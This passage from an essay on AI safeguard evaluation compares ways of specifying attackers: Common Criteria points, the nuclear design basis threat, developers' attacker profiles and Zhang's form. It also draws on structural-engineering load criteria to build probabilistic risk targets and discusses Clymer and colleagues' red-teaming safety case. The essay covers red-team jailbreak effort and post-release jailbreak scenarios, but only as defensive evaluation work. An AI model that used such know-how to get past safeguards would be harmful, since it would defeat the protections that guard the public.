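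The scoring method is easy to try on a jailbreak. Red-teamers took 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, to find one attack on an Anthropic classifier, which scores 4 points for time. If the work took an expert, that adds 6 points, and if the expert needed only public information, an ordinary account and an ordinary computer, those add none. The total is then 10, the lowest score in the enhanced-basic band.

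This scoring departs from Kerckhoffs's principle, since a maker can earn up to 11 points by keeping the design secret. That may be reasonable for a product whose plans are hard to obtain, but the maker loses those points if the plans leak. The scale has no line for money or the number of tries, which matter a great deal for attacks on AI models. It also tops out too low for the strongest thieves. One expert who needs more than six months already scores 25 (6 for expertise and 19 for time), so an attack that takes a hundred people a full year falls in the same top band.

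### The nuclear design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, chooses the kind of attacker they defend against. Its official description of this attacker is called the design basis threat.

The commission's staff review reports on terrorist groups, their methods and their weapons, consult the intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and judge which capabilities a plant might realistically face. They then recommend a list of attacker characteristics to the commissioners, who decide. The resulting public regulation describes the attackers in general terms, as well-trained and dedicated people who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and may have help from inside the plant. The number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bombs remain secret, because real attackers could use a published number to decide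 how many people to bring. Plant operators receive the details and design their defences around them. A mock attack force tests those defences at least every three years.

The design basis threat also limits the operator's duty. The operator must defeat any attack it describes, and the state's armed forces, police and intelligence services are responsible for the rest. Since 1967 American rules have excused plant owners from defending against an attack by an "enemy of the United States", which includes foreign governments.

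The commission revises the description when the threat changes. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, the year after a truck bomb exploded under the World Trade Center. Until September 2001, the regulation described an assault by "several persons". In April 2003, the commission ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker by October 2004. Its revised regulation of 2007 covers several groups attacking at once through different entrances, bombs carried by boat, and cyberattacks. It does not require operators to fend off a hijacked airliner, the weapon used in 2001. The commission left that to the military and to aviation security.

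*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American compliance frameworks, including the nuclear industry's security rules, for lessons on regulating AI security. Its strictest option for AI, government-enforced standards, includes protection against foreign states. The SL5 draft also calls for private companies to prepare for an attacker that a nuclear operator may leave to the government. An AI developer can't leave the whole problem to the government, because an intelligence service that steals weights works through the company's own staff and computers. But the nuclear example suggests that a standard should specify which attackers are the company's responsibility and what the state will do about the others.

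### How developers describe the people who might misuse a model

For misuse, each developer writes its own description of the attacker. Among the twelve safety policies that Zhang surveyed, Magic's has the most detailed description, a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, and at least one policy has none. Amazon's comes fairly close to Magic's. It describes a moderately skilled cyber attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, but sets no budget or deadline. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft refers to low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert attackers, and explains some of these labels by level of education. For cyberattacks, it also mentions "a well-resourced and expert actor" without specifying the resources.

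A tester can use Magic's description to work out roughly whom to recruit, when to stop and how much computing to pay for. "Well-resourced" is too vague for this, since it could describe a gang with $50,000 or a ministry with $50 million. Zhang points out that several of the same policies promise realistic testing. Under OpenAI's, for instance, tests are meant to approximate the high end of what attackers would get out of a model. Without a description of the attacker, nobody can check whether a test was as realistic as promised.

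Even the number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker it assumes. Zhang asks whether a tester should count a success within five attempts or within a hundred. For an attack that works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five independent attempts and 87% in a hundred. A developer could report either figure, and readers would know which one matters only if the developer also described the attacker's patience and budget.

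Zhang's remedy is a form with six rows, one for each attribute. The tester picks a tier in every row before testing begins. Zhang fills in the form for a radicalised graduate researcher who has been planning alone for several months.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Redefines what is thought possible | Tier 2: runs and controls their own copy of a model |
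| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Tier 3: some specific expertise, can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | A lasting institution | Tier 1: works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Tier 2: shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 1: under $1,000 |
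| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Tier 4: one to six months |

The researcher has little money but plenty of time and knowledge. Because they already know the science, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps them plan, and using people with doctorates rather than undergraduates as stand-ins. A label like "moderately capable" would hide the difference between this researcher and a small criminal gang with more money and less knowledge.

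The boundaries between tiers for money and time come from records of real attackers, while the other four rows rest mainly on existing theories and classifications. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, the upper limit of the second financial tier. The attacks of September 2001 cost about $900,000 and fall in the third. Of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five took ten days or less to plan, and 98% took less than three years. There is little evidence on the most expensive attacks, and Zhang calls the highest financial tier preliminary.

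The form leaves some ambiguity. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience of AI beyond basic consumer products, which fits the first tier of technical sophistication, but the profile assigns the second. The difference matters for a test of safeguards because someone in the first tier uses the developer's product and faces its refusals, classifiers and account bans, whereas someone in the second can run a downloaded model on their own computer, where most of these safeguards are absent. If the inventor of a scale can assign the wrong tier in a worked example, two laboratories could easily disagree about the same attacker. The written profile does at least let a reader spot the mismatch.

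### How many attackers there are

Naming a class of attacker specifies how capable it is and how much effort it spends on an operation, but usually not how often it attacks. RAND's scores are estimates of how likely one operation is to succeed, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises if many operations take place. Suppose an SL3 system stops nine out of ten OC3 operations, which seems a fair reading of "can likely thwart". The chance that the weights are stolen in a given year is then 10% with one operation and about 65% with ten independent operations, even though the company is at SL3 in both cases.

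RAND's definitions give a hint of how often the most capable classes of operation occur. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. These figures cover operations against all targets, so we can't tell from them how many would be aimed at AI companies.

The number of attackers arguably matters less for theft than for misuse. Few groups can mount an OC5 operation, so an estimate of how many will try can't be as far off. But the losses from a single theft are permanent, and even a few attempts may be too many if each has a fair chance of success. The uncertainty is more obvious for misuse, where there could be a hundred novices or a hundred thousand.

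A developer could add the number of attackers to the description and require, say, that the safeguards hold against 10,000 novices a year. Wang and colleagues include the number of malicious users among their questions for this reason. This is more informative, but it relies on a forecast, and the named-attacker approach doesn't provide a method for making one.

### Attackers who fall between two tiers

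RAND's attacker budgets rise from $10,000 at OC2 to $1 million at OC3, and from $10 million at OC4 to $1 billion at OC5. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. A team of four with $100,000 is too strong for OC2, so it belongs to OC3, and a company that wants to stop it should aim for SL3. A company that stays at SL2 can't tell from its rating whether it would stop this team, because it would be rated SL2 whether its defences failed against a $20,000 operation or held against a $900,000 one. AI may also help attackers move up a tier, and a company can't tell from its rating how much margin it has before that becomes a problem.

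Using a single scale also means assuming that attackers' abilities all increase together. Insiders don't fit this assumption because their strength is access. RAND solved this by including measures against both insiders and outside syndicates in SL3. This is safe, but a company worried about only one of these threats has to implement the measures against both.

Finer descriptions help with both problems. The Common Criteria give a number of points, so a buyer who sees the full score can tell a product that barely reached a level from one that nearly reached the next. Zhang's form lets each attribute vary separately, so an insider can have privileged access and no money. But finer descriptions also make results harder to compare. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four make 12,500 possible profiles. If each developer picks a different handful, their results will be no easier to compare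 than they are now. A regulator or customer may find five coarse tiers that everybody uses more useful than thousands of precise profiles.

### Choosing an attacker who is easy to beat

A developer that writes its own description of the attacker has an obvious incentive to describe one who is capable only of attacks its safeguards already stop. The system will then pass, even if the test is run honestly.

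There is some evidence from the nuclear industry that such pressure exists even when a regulator writes the description. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had revised the design basis threat after 2001. It found the process generally logical and well defined. But the commission's staff had asked the industry to comment on a draft, and after the industry objected to some of the weapons, partly because of cost, the staff removed some of them from their recommendations. The auditors said the process created the appearance that industry could influence what should have been an assessment of the terrorist threat, though they did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result.

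For AI the evidence is less direct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. Several developers measured their risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. These findings show that the policies leave room for a developer to choose a weak attacker on purpose and that outsiders would have trouble noticing, though they don't prove that any developer has done so.

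Defenders of named attackers can answer that a precise description at least exposes a bad choice. Anyone who thinks critical infrastructure faces stronger attackers than an undergraduate with $1 million can tell Magic so and propose a different attacker. A policy that mentions only "well-resourced" actors gives critics nothing as specific to dispute. Zhang similarly answers the complaint that developers reasonably worry about different attackers by saying that a common form shows where they disagree without forcing them to agree. Zhang also wants developers to fill in the form before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. That would stop a developer from choosing the attacker after seeing the results, though not from choosing a weak one at the start.

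A developer could also let a government or industry body choose the attacker. Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to set the highest bar, and industry-run standards to be more lenient so that companies will join. But a regulator still needs a reason to pick one attacker over another, and the tiers do not provide one. RAND says the same of its security levels. A company can use them to find out what it would take to stop a crime syndicate, but not whether that is enough. The answer depends on how much harm a stronger attacker would do and how likely such an attack is.

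## How structural engineers choose a design load

Structural engineers decide how strong a storm or earthquake a building should withstand. They choose one so rare that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the force it exerts is the design load. They can't design for the worst possible storm, because nobody knows how bad it would be.

Until the 1960s, according to NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, building codes required engineers to keep the stress in a structure below some fraction of the stress at which it would fail. A limit of 60%, for example, gave a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose these factors from experience, and no one knew how likely the resulting buildings were to fail. This worked well enough while building methods changed slowly, but a series of natural disasters in the late 1960s and 1970s exposed weaknesses in the codes.

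In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. In it, Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues derived safety factors from the probability of failure because, they wrote, "absolute reliability is an unattainable goal". The American standard for building loads, now the American Society of Civil Engineers' ASCE 7, adopted their factors in 1982.

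### From wind records to an exceedance curve

The method starts with measurements. Pintar, Simiu and colleagues collected records of strong gusts from 1,180 American weather stations to prepare wind maps for ASCE 7 (*Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Wind Speeds With Specified Mean Recurrence Intervals*, 2015). They discarded stations with suspect data or less than 15 years of service, which left 575.

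The traditional approach keeps only the strongest gust of each year. Pintar and colleagues instead used gusts above a high threshold, which yields more data from the same record. A single storm can produce several such gusts, so they grouped gusts that came close together and kept the strongest in each group. They also treated thunderstorm winds separately from other winds.

An engineer can use data like these to draw an exceedance curve, which shows how many times a year, on average, the wind exceeds each speed. For moderate winds, the engineer can find the rate by counting. If gusts exceeded 60 miles per hour in eight storms over 20 years, the rate is 0.4 per year. Counting doesn't work for a wind that comes once in 700 years on average, because a 20-year record probably doesn't contain one.

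Extreme-value statistics, the study of the largest values in a set of data, extends the curve beyond the record. Its theorems show that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of many different processes follow one of a few families of curves. Wind engineers usually use the Gumbel family. For a single type of wind, it gives the expected number of storms per year with gusts above a high speed y as

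exp(−(y − ω)/ψ)

where ω and ψ are numbers fitted to the station's record. To find the speed that the wind exceeds once in N years on average, the engineer sets this expression equal to 1/N and solves for y:

y = ω + ψ ln N

If ω is 50 miles per hour and ψ is 7, the 50-year gust is about 77 miles per hour and the 700-year gust about 96. A gust ten times rarer is always faster by the same amount, which is about 16 miles per hour here.

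The formula gives an answer for any N, even one far beyond the range of the data. Pintar and colleagues mapped winds with return periods up to 100,000 years. According to ASCE's *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods*, the standard error of the estimated speeds is about 7 to 9 miles per hour for a 700-year wind and 13 to 16 for a 100,000-year wind.

These errors hold only if the Gumbel curve has the right shape, which a short record can't establish. Some studies have found that a curve with a maximum possible wind speed fits the data better. In one version that Pintar and colleagues also mapped, no gust can exceed ω + 10ψ. Under the Gumbel curve with the same ω and ψ, a gust exceeds that speed about once in 22,000 years. Estimating the shape from the data made the team's results notably less certain. The Gumbel curve is the conventional choice and the more cautious one for very rare winds.

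Hurricanes strike any one weather station too rarely to base the design wind speed on its records. In hurricane-prone regions, design speeds come from modelling instead, according to Professional Roofing's *A revised approach to wind load calculations*.

### Return periods

The return period of a wind speed is the inverse of the chance that the wind exceeds it in any one year. A 700-year wind has a yearly chance of 1 in 700, or about 0.14%. Such a wind could come two years in a row, and Zhou and Fong (2026), in *Lost in Load Factors*, warn against the common belief that it comes once every 700 years.

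The chance of getting through one year without a stronger wind is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − 1/T)^n, so the chance of at least one stronger wind in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A building designed for a 100-year wind has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of meeting a stronger wind over 50 years. For a 700-year wind, the chance is about 7%. The chance of collapse is lower, because most buildings can withstand somewhat more than their design load.

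Wind speed rises slowly with rarity. Zhou and Fong quote a formula that Peterka and Shahid derived in 1998 from long records of winds outside hurricane zones. In this formula, the speed of a T-year wind is 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T) times the speed of a 50-year wind. The force on a building grows with the square of the wind speed.

| Return period (years) | Chance of a stronger wind in 50 years | Speed relative to 50-year wind | Force relative to 50-year wind |
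|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 39% | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 15% | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| 700 | 7% | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| 1,700 | 3% | 1.35 | 1.83 |
| 3,000 | 1.7% | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.53 | 2.34 |

A 10,000-year wind is about 14 times less likely to be exceeded in a given year than a 700-year wind, but its force is less than 50% greater. Before 2010, ASCE 7 gave engineers the 50-year wind speed and required them to multiply the resulting force by 1.6 for an ordinary building. As the table shows, this gives the force of a 700-year wind. The maps now show the 700-year speed directly.

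### Risk categories

Engineers have to design for a rarer wind when a building's failure would do more harm. ASCE 7 sorts buildings into four risk categories, and Engineering Express' *ASCE 7 Risk Category Background* reprints part of the definitions. Category I is for buildings that would endanger few people if they failed, such as farm buildings and minor storage, and its design wind has a return period of 300 years. Category III includes places where more than 300 people assemble (1,700 years), and Category IV is for essential buildings such as hospitals (3,000 years). Category II is for all other buildings (700 years).

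*Basic design wind speed*, a table in New York City's building code, gives these as wind speeds of 110, 117, 127 and 132 miles per hour. A hospital in the city therefore has to withstand a wind ten times rarer than a storage shed does, but that wind is only 20% faster and exerts 44% more force.

Some facilities have stricter targets. According to ASCE, certain liquefied natural gas facilities must be designed for a wind with no more than a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or a 10,000-year wind.

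### Load and resistance factors

Once engineers have the design loads, they need to know how strong to make each beam and column. Strength is uncertain too, since steel and concrete vary and builders make mistakes. Load and resistance factor design, the format that the National Bureau of Standards chose in 1980, makes a separate allowance for each uncertainty:

φR ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

R is the strength the code's formulas predict for the beam, and the resistance factor φ, usually below 1, allows for a beam weaker than predicted. Each Q is the effect of one kind of load on the beam, and its load factor γ, usually above 1, allows for a load heavier than expected.

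For an ordinary floor, the bureau proposed factors of 1.2 for dead load, the weight of the structure itself, and 1.6 for live load, the weight of people and furniture. Live load gets the larger factor because it is harder to predict. Suppose the dead load's effect on a beam is 50 units and the live load's is 40. The factored loads add up to 1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 40 = 124. If φ is 0.9, the beam needs a predicted strength of at least 124/0.9, or about 138.

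Adding up the maximums of several loads that vary over time would be too cautious, because the loads rarely peak together. The bureau assumed that one load reaches its highest value in 50 years while the others are at whatever level happens to be present at that moment. Its combination for wind therefore includes the full wind load but only half the live load.

Separate factors also prevent a mistake that a single safety factor can hide. The bureau gives the example of a structure whose weight presses down on one side with 400 pounds per square inch while the wind pulls up with 500, leaving a net pull of 100. If the material can take 200, the structure has an apparent safety factor of two, but a 20% rise in the wind load is enough to raise the upward stress to 600 and the net pull to the material's limit. Some engineers have blamed this mistake for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge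 in England.

### The reliability index

An engineer designing a building looks up the factors in a standard. The committee that writes the standard chooses those factors, and for that it needs a measure of how likely a structure is to fail.

Suppose that a beam's strength R and the load Q on it are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They have means μR and μQ and standard deviations σR and σQ. The beam fails if the margin R − Q is less than zero. The mean of this margin is μR − μQ. The variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √(σR² + σQ²). The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero:

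β = (μR − μQ) / √(σR² + σQ²)

The margin is also normally distributed, so the probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

For example, let the mean strength be 150 and the mean load 100, with standard deviations of 15 and 20. Then

β = (150 − 100) / √(15² + 20²) = 50 / 25 = 2

and the probability of failure is about 2.3%. If both standard deviations were 10, β would be about 3.5 and the probability of failure about 0.02%. The average strength is 1.5 times the average load in both cases, yet the second beam is about a hundred times less likely to fail. This is why a safety factor alone doesn't tell an engineer how safe a structure is.

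Many real loads don't follow a bell curve, so Ellingwood and his colleagues used a computer program that replaces each distribution with a bell curve matching it near the most likely point of failure. They often had too little data to know the true distributions and had to estimate some of the uncertainty by judgement. They call a failure probability calculated from uncertain distributions "notional", meaning that it is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how many structures will fail.

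They still had to decide what β should be. They calculated it for many beams, columns and walls that met the codes of the time, and found that typical values depended on the load.

| Main loads | Typical β | Notional chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dead plus live load or snow | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| Combinations with wind | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Combinations with earthquakes | 1.75 | 4% |

They then chose load factors that would give new buildings about the same reliability. This made buildings more consistent without making them much safer or more expensive on average. It didn't justify accepting a higher chance of failure in an earthquake than under heavy snow. Ellingwood and his colleagues saw arguments on both sides and left the question for the profession to debate.

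The gap has since narrowed for wind. McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018) found in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals* that the 300- to 3,000-year maps make buildings outside the tropics about as reliable against wind as against gravity loads.

### Setting a target for failure instead of the load

Two buildings designed for loads with the same return period can have different chances of failing. Until recently, ASCE 7 set snow loads by multiplying the 50-year load by 1.6 everywhere. Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that this gave Minneapolis more protection than it needed and Baltimore too little. Minneapolis gets plenty of snow every winter, and its worst winters are not much worse than its typical ones. Baltimore's snow usually melts between storms, but several heavy storms during an unusual cold spell could leave far more snow on its roofs than a normal winter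 does.

The 2022 edition of ASCE 7 sets the snow load separately for each place so that an ordinary building reaches a β of 3.0 everywhere, or about three failures a year per 100,000 buildings. The committee now fixes the chance of failure instead of the design load's return period, so the return period varies from place to place. Baltimore's design ground snow load, including the safety factor, rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot.

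Earthquake engineers had already made a similar change. Their maps used to show the shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which has a return period of about 2,475 years. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, calculated how likely buildings designed for that shaking were to collapse. They used the formula

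yearly chance of collapse = ∫ H(c) f(c) dc

Here H(c), taken from the exceedance curve, is the yearly chance that shaking at the site exceeds a level c. The function f(c) describes how likely c is to be the level at which the building would collapse. Nobody knows that level exactly, because it depends on the details of the construction and the earthquake. Luco and colleagues assumed that a building has a 10% chance of collapsing in shaking as strong as the map shows.

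The maps showed similar shaking for a site near San Francisco and one near Memphis, 1.38 and 1.29 times the acceleration of gravity for a short, stiff building. But the chance of collapse in 50 years was 1.1% near San Francisco and 0.7% near Memphis. The difference came mainly from the shapes of the exceedance curves. A weak building can collapse in shaking below the mapped level, and how much more often that weaker shaking occurs depends on the place. To give both sites a 1% chance of collapse, the design shaking had to rise slightly near San Francisco, to 1.44, and fall near Memphis, to 1.04.

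Luco and colleagues chose 1% partly because it was roughly the average for existing designs in the western states, so this target, too, came from current practice. ASCE 7 has used maps of this kind since its 2010 edition. It also accepts a stated chance of collapse if the strongest shaking considered in design occurs. According to Structure magazine's *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives*, that chance is 10% for ordinary buildings, 6% for Category III and 3% for essential buildings.

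Not every building meets these targets. For more than 20 years, map-makers capped the design shaking near known faults, which left buildings at higher risk, mainly in coastal California, according to *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions*. FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions* also cites studies in which some types of code-compliant building had more than a 10% chance of collapsing in that shaking. But because the targets are explicit numbers, engineers can check whether designs meet them.

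### What the method assumes

The method needs a usable record of similar events. Wind engineers have hundreds of stations, and they can combine a station's estimates with those of its neighbours to reduce the effect of one unusual record, but a single event can still matter. One station between Atlanta and Birmingham recorded a gust of nearly 100 miles per hour, while its other readings ranged from about 30 to 70. Pintar and colleagues found no physical reason to exclude the gust, so they kept it, although it made the curve fit less well.

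It also assumes that past frequencies are a guide to future ones. The formula for the chance over n years uses the same chance for every year, and climate change makes that assumption harder to defend for wind and snow.

The formula for β depends on the load being independent of the strength of the structure. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the margin is σR² + σQ² − 2ρσRσQ. A correlation of −0.5 would mean that weaker beams tend to get heavier loads. In the example with a β of 2, it would lower β to about 1.6 and raise the chance of failure from 2.3% to 5%. Independence is a reasonable assumption for storms, but not for bombings, because an attacker can choose a weak building.

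Finally, the public or its representatives have to agree on a tolerable risk. In his account of the 1980 work for NIST, Ellingwood lists three ways to set a target: by studying designs that people have accepted in the past, by professional consensus, or by law or regulation. The 1980 committee derived its target from accepted designs and then submitted it for professional consensus, with a public review before the standard changed. It didn't have to ask the public what failure rate was acceptable, because thousands of existing buildings showed what level of safety people were used to.

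## The case for choosing the attacker by probability

The third proposal is to treat attackers the way structural engineers treat storms. A developer would estimate how often people attempt attacks of each strength, decide how often it can tolerate a successful one, and design and test its safeguards to match. Most parts of the engineering method have a counterpart in AI security.

| Structural engineering | AI security |
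|---|---|
| Load, such as the force of a wind | Attacker effort, such as the hours someone spends on an attempt |
| Resistance, such as the strength of a beam | The effort it takes to get past the safeguard |
| How many storms a year exceed each wind speed | How many attempts a year exceed each level of effort |
| The 100-year wind | The 100-year attacker, whose effort only one attempt per century exceeds on average |
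| Risk category of the building | Harm that a successful attempt would do |
| Tolerable chance of failure | Tolerable number of successes per year |

An expert can mount a stronger attack in an hour than a novice can, so a developer would need either a separate curve for each skill level or a way to convert everyone's time into equivalent hours for a standard tester.

How often a regulator can accept a successful attack depends on how much damage each one would do. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected loss of $10 million a year from misuse of a model. If each successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, the regulator can accept one per century, or one every 10,000 years if the damage would be $100 billion. The same calculation works for theft of the model's weights, where the damage includes whatever the thieves later do with their copy.

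### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that attempts backed by at least h hours of work occur

200 × (h/10)^−1.5

times a year, for any h of ten or more. Then 200 attempts a year involve at least ten hours, but only one every five years involves at least 1,000 hours, since 200 × 100^−1.5 = 0.2. To find the attacker with a return period of T years, the developer sets the expression equal to 1/T and solves for h:

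h = 10 × (200T)^(1/1.5)

For a target of one success per century (T = 100), this gives about 7,400 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. A safeguard that takes longer than that to beat is good enough.

The exponent determines how quickly attempts become rarer as effort rises. Doubling the hours cuts the number of attempts by about 65% at an exponent of −1.5, but only by half at −1. At −1, the 100-year attacker has 200,000 hours, which is 100 people working for a year, the workforce of an operation in RAND's fourth tier. All the curves in this table start from the same 200 attempts a year.

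| Return period | Hours, exponent −2 | Hours, exponent −1.5 | Hours, exponent −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 140 | 340 | 2,000 |
| 10 years | 450 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 100 years | 1,400 | 7,400 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 years | 4,500 | 34,000 | 2,000,000 |

Anthropic's red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on its newest classifiers. If those hours counted as a single attempt, they would match an 11-year attacker on the middle curve. On the last curve, real attackers would exceed that effort more than once a year.

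The results depend heavily on the tail of the curve, which describes rare and extreme attempts. Wind engineers have a milder form of this problem. A 10,000-year wind exerts less than 50% more force than a 700-year wind, so an engineer who misjudges the tail may still be close to the right design. The 10,000-year attacker has almost six times as many hours as the 700-year attacker on the middle curve here, and 14 times as many on the last curve.

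More data would help, but even a perfect record of 200 attempts, with the hours for each, would leave the exponent uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. The 100-year attacker could then have anywhere from 3,300 to 21,000 hours. This range also depends on the same exponent holding from ten hours to many thousands, which a single year's record can't establish.

A developer in this position could report how heavy a tail its safeguard can withstand. It shouldn't publish a single figure for the 100-year attacker as though it were a measurement. For example, a safeguard that takes 7,400 hours to beat meets the target if the tail's exponent is −1.5 or steeper, but if the exponent is −1, attackers will beat it about once every four years. Readers who disagree about the tail can then see what their estimates imply for the safeguard.

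Uncertainty about the safeguard's strength also affects the risk. Suppose that, based on the red team's results, beating the safeguard is equally likely to take 2,000 or 20,000 hours. On the middle curve, attackers exceed the lower figure about once in 14 years and the higher one about once in 450. The two rates average one success in 27 years, almost all of it due to the possibility that the safeguard is weak. Engineers account for this kind of uncertainty with a resistance factor below 1. A developer could do the same by counting only part of the effort its red team needed.

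### A safety case based on expected harm

Clymer and colleagues give an example with nearly all the same parts, though they don't use the engineers' vocabulary. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In their example, an imaginary developer has a chatbot that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a threshold for the expected harm the chatbot may add each year and has to show that the safeguards keep the chatbot below it.

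The estimate of resistance comes from red teaming. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's). Each red-teamer's results form an evasion curve, which shows how many requests they had got fulfilled after a given amount of time.

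Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tests them separately. In the main test, it only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second red team tries to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the time a novice would have to spend on evasion to get r requests answered.

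Experts estimate the load. For the formula R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, they estimate the yearly number of attempts (a), the damage from a success (D) and the time that novices will invest (f). An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The experts also estimate p_none(t), the chance that someone succeeds after time t without the chatbot. Tests of the unguarded chatbot help them estimate p_pre(t), the chance of success with its help, and Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day.

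To find p_post, the chance of success with the guarded chatbot, the developer delays the unguarded curve by the evasion time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers. Without safeguards, getting them takes 20 days. If evading safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 80, and someone who gives up after two months never reaches it.

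Putting each success curve into the formula gives the yearly risk in that situation. What the developer has to keep below the threshold is the uplift, the difference between the risk with the guarded chatbot and the risk with no chatbot:

U = R_post − R_none

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The average chance of success is 0.1% with no chatbot, 2% with an unguarded one and 0.2% with a guarded one. R_none is then $10 million a year, R_post is $20 million, and the uplift is $10 million.

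The paper's equation for R_none appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unguarded chatbot, instead of p_none, which the paper defines as the chance of success with no chatbot. As written, the equation would put R_none at $200 million in this example and the uplift at minus $180 million, which would mean that releasing the chatbot makes the world safer.

With the right curve in place, the calculation has the same form as the one earthquake engineers use. The number of attempts per year that last longer than t is an exceedance curve, H(t). Integrating by parts turns the expected number of successes per year into

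∫ H(t) p′(t) dt

where p′(t), the slope of the success curve, describes how likely an attempt is to succeed at time t. Luco and colleagues combined an exceedance curve for shaking with the likely collapse level of a building in the same way. The developer therefore doesn't have to pick a single design attacker, because every attempt counts in proportion to its chance of success.

### Six assumptions

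Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | When it would understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work | The chatbot opens up a faster route |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | News about the chatbot sets off a wave of attempts |
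| Attempts are independent | Attackers learn from one another |
| The chatbot affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also encourages more people to try |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They find other requests that the safeguards let through |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | A jailbreak lets them benefit from asking far more |

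Some of these are easy to handle. For the last one, the developer can set the daily number of requests to the most a novice could use. Independence is harder to handle, because a higher value of a adds separate attempts but doesn't represent a discovery that helps all of them at once.

The red team adds another safety margin. Its members are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards, own no shares in the company and may start with whichever requests are easiest. These choices should make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against real novices. But because the margin is spread over many separate choices, nobody can say how large it is in total. Engineers keep their allowances for load and resistance in separate, visible factors partly to avoid this problem. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could raise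 false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

### Testing after release

Unlike a building in a storm, a safeguard can be repaired during an attack. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It releases the chatbot only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, it keeps testing with red-teamers who may work for months, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If it predicts from these tests that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

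A simulation tests whether responding within a month is fast enough. Simulated novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak disables the safeguards, and everyone's chance of success then grows at the rate it would without them. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. Averaged over many runs, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

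This margin depends on the example's parameters, which Clymer and colleagues call highly uncertain. They describe the simulation as a toy model and the one-month limit as arbitrary, and they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. For slower threats, though, the simulation can estimate how long a safeguard can stay broken before the expected harm becomes unacceptable, which a one-off test can't do.

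### Surveys where records are thin

Clymer and colleagues say experts should estimate a and f(t), but they don't propose realistic values themselves. There are far fewer records of serious attacks involving AI than of storms, so researchers have begun to ask experts and forecasters for estimates instead.

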